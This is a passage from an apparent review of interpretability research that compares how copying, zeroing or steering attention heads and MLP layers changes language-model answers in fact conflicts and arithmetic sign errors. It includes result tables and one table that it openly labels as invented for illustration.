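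It then took the prompts on which a model gave the contradicting answer and counted how often an intervention switched the output to the other answer. In one test, it copied a whole attention layer's output from the twin. In others, it used direct logit attribution to choose 30 heads for each prompt, then copied their outputs from the twin, set them to zero, or used JuICE to strengthen 30 heads that favoured the wanted answer. It repeated these tests with real facts from the DynamicQA dataset, planting altered versions alongside the originals. Each cell gives the success rate for invented facts, then for real ones.

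| Model | Best single layer, copied | 30 heads, copied | 30 heads, zeroed | 30 heads, JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4%, 14.1% | 68.1%, 47.8% | 64.6%, 43.4% | 96.0%, 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9%, 42.5% | 80.5%, 52.6% | 43.2%, 46.2% | 91.5%, 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5%, 30.3% | 97.8%, 61.1% | 47.6%, 51.6% | 99.4%, 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6%, 27.4% | 92.1%, 35.4% | 42.5%, 33.1% | 83.9%, 48.3% |

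Copying 30 heads worked better than copying a layer in every model. A layer in these models has 25 to 32 heads, so the advantage doesn't come from changing more heads. Part of the advantage may come from choosing the heads separately for each prompt while using the same layer for all prompts. The paper's general conclusion that heads work better than layers also depends on the edit. For invented facts, zeroing 30 heads did worse than copying one layer in three of the four models.

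Many of the 30 heads supported both answers. Excluding these left an average of 7 to 14 heads for invented facts, and zeroing only those raised the success rate from 43.2% to 84.0% in Llama-3.2-1B and from 47.6% to 99.4% in OPT-2.7B. Zeroing fewer heads presumably worked better because the shared heads also supported the wanted answer. With real facts, excluding the shared heads made zeroing less effective in all four models, slightly in some and clearly in others.

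Few heads were useful for every fact. For invented facts, copying only the heads that ranked near the top on at least half of the prompts switched 4.7% of answers in GPT-2 XL and 51.5% in Qwen3-4B. The paper concludes that a universal circuit for such conflicts is unlikely. The comparison between the models is rough, since GPT-2 XL had only 5 such heads and Qwen3-4B had 24. Switching half of the answers with 24 shared heads is also a substantial effect.

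Even the highest success rates don't show that these heads store the universities. A copied output contains whatever the twin's earlier layers had computed, including anything its MLPs recalled. A better test of storage would copy the heads' weights from the twin instead of their outputs, much as Sun and colleagues did for instruction following. If changing only those weights made the model give the other university, that would be much stronger evidence that the heads store the universities.

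### Sign errors in mathematics

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) shows how far location and control can diverge in a different kind of task. It examines solutions in which a model does the arithmetic correctly but writes one wrong plus or minus sign. The solutions cover determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts, and come from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers replayed each solution up to the wrong sign, removed something, and measured how much the wrong sign's lead over the correct one changed.

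The table shows results for determinants on cases they had not used to choose the components. They replaced a head's output with its average in Llama and Qwen, and with zeros in Gemma and Mistral. For MLP layers, they removed only the part of the output along a "sign direction" that separates minus from plus. The single-head column gives the largest reduction they found.

| Model | One head | One MLP layer | Five MLP layers | Five random MLP layers | Signs changed by the chosen five |
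|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 | 41 of 192 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 | 24 of 147 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 | 22 of 126 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 | 11 of 142 |
| Phi-4-14B | not tested | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 | 2 of 150 |

No single head changed a sign in any model tested. In Phi-4, where they tested heads only on the cases used for selection, one head reduced the lead by 0.46, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the test. Removing five MLP layers together had a much larger effect in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. In Mistral, the average effect was nearly the same as that of removing random layers, and in Phi-4, removing random layers had a larger effect than removing the chosen ones.

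The comparison is biased towards MLPs because it sets five layers against one head. When Agarwal and colleagues zeroed a whole group of heads in Gemma on integration problems, the lead fell by 0.80, close to the 0.91 drop from the MLP layers. The safer conclusion is that ablating a single head or MLP layer reveals little on this task.

They next subtracted the sign direction at the chosen sites, at three times the basic strength. On integration problems, this changed 81% of Llama's wrong minus signs but only 4% of Phi-4's, even though the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for all of Phi-4's errors. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 signs across all the models. Phi-4's signs are hard to change partly because the wrong sign has a very large lead on determinants (median 17.8 logits) and about 15 layers contribute to it.

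The edit changed correct answers as well as wrong ones. On determinants, it spoiled 131 of 138 correct minus signs in Llama and none of the 72 correct plus signs. The direction controls whether the model writes a minus, regardless of whether the minus is correct, much as L10H7 controls whether GPT-2 small repeats a word, regardless of whether the resulting statement is true.

### Measuring how localised the control is

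Agarwal and colleagues count Phi-4 as well localised because its decisions peak late. But a quarter of a network is a large area, and a signal that 15 layers write is not local in the sense that matters for an intervention. The number of components a researcher has to change would be a more useful measure.

We can rank the components on one set of prompts, then apply the same edit to the top 1, 3, 10 and so on and test the model on a different set. The invented figures below show the percentage of answers that change in three models, with random heads for comparison.

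| Heads removed | Localised | Spread out | Redundant | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 62% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 24% | 58% | 2% |
| 50 | 66% | 64% | 65% | 9% |

Removing 50 heads, without testing smaller or larger numbers, would give nearly the same result for all three models. The full curve shows that one head accounts for most of the effect in the first model, many heads each contribute a little in the second, and backup heads in the third hide the effect until most of them are removed. As in single ablations, the random heads should come from the same layers as the chosen ones.

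*Where Knowledge Collides* plots such a curve for copied outputs, from 1% to 15% of each model's heads. Success rises steeply and then flattens, at about 2% of heads in Qwen3-4B and OPT-2.7B and 5% in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. That is 20 to 26 heads in three of the models and 60 in GPT-2 XL, which has the most heads. Random heads did consistently worse on the real facts, the only facts tested with this control. Kahardipraja and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed heads. In all three of their models, removing the first 20 context heads produced more than half of the largest gain in stored answers. Both results suggest that a few dozen heads control the answer, rather than one head or the whole network.

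The number of components edited means little unless the strength of the edit stays fixed. Ortu and colleagues changed only two attention weights, but multiplied them by a factor of α = 5. A strong enough edit to a few heads can outweigh the combined effect of many others, so a fair comparison would plot one curve for α = 0 and separate curves for larger or negative values.

Such curves could also show whether memory heads are fewer than context heads. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, report a similar pattern in models of about a billion parameters. They gave the models worked examples of a task and looked for the heads whose average output, inserted into a run with scrambled examples, best restored the right answer. On tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, a few heads stood out consistently. On tasks that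 require understanding a passage, such as judging its sentiment, the effects were less concentrated, and the top heads were mostly different.

Wang and colleagues also changed 2% to 20% of the heads and compared the results with those from changing random heads outside the top group. Adding the top heads' average outputs to prompts without examples helped much more on the stored-knowledge tasks than on the passage tasks, where it hurt performance in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This fits the idea that recall depends on fewer heads, but the evidence is indirect. None of the tasks involved a conflict between a stored answer and one in the prompt, and the top heads carry information about which task to perform. One of the stored-knowledge tasks is capitalising a word, which requires no fact about the world.

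The last curve to plot should show the damage an intervention does. Experiments on heads could use the tests Meng and colleagues used for ROME, which covered paraphrases, similar subjects and the repetitiveness of generated text. After an intervention meant to change the answer about Poland, a researcher would rephrase the question about Poland, ask about the Czech Republic, and have the model write a paragraph. Testing only the target prompt can miss serious damage. When Meng and colleagues inserted facts into GPT-J by ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, the model preferred the new answer on 100% of the edited prompts, but its preference for the right answer about similar subjects fell from 83.0% to 10.3%.
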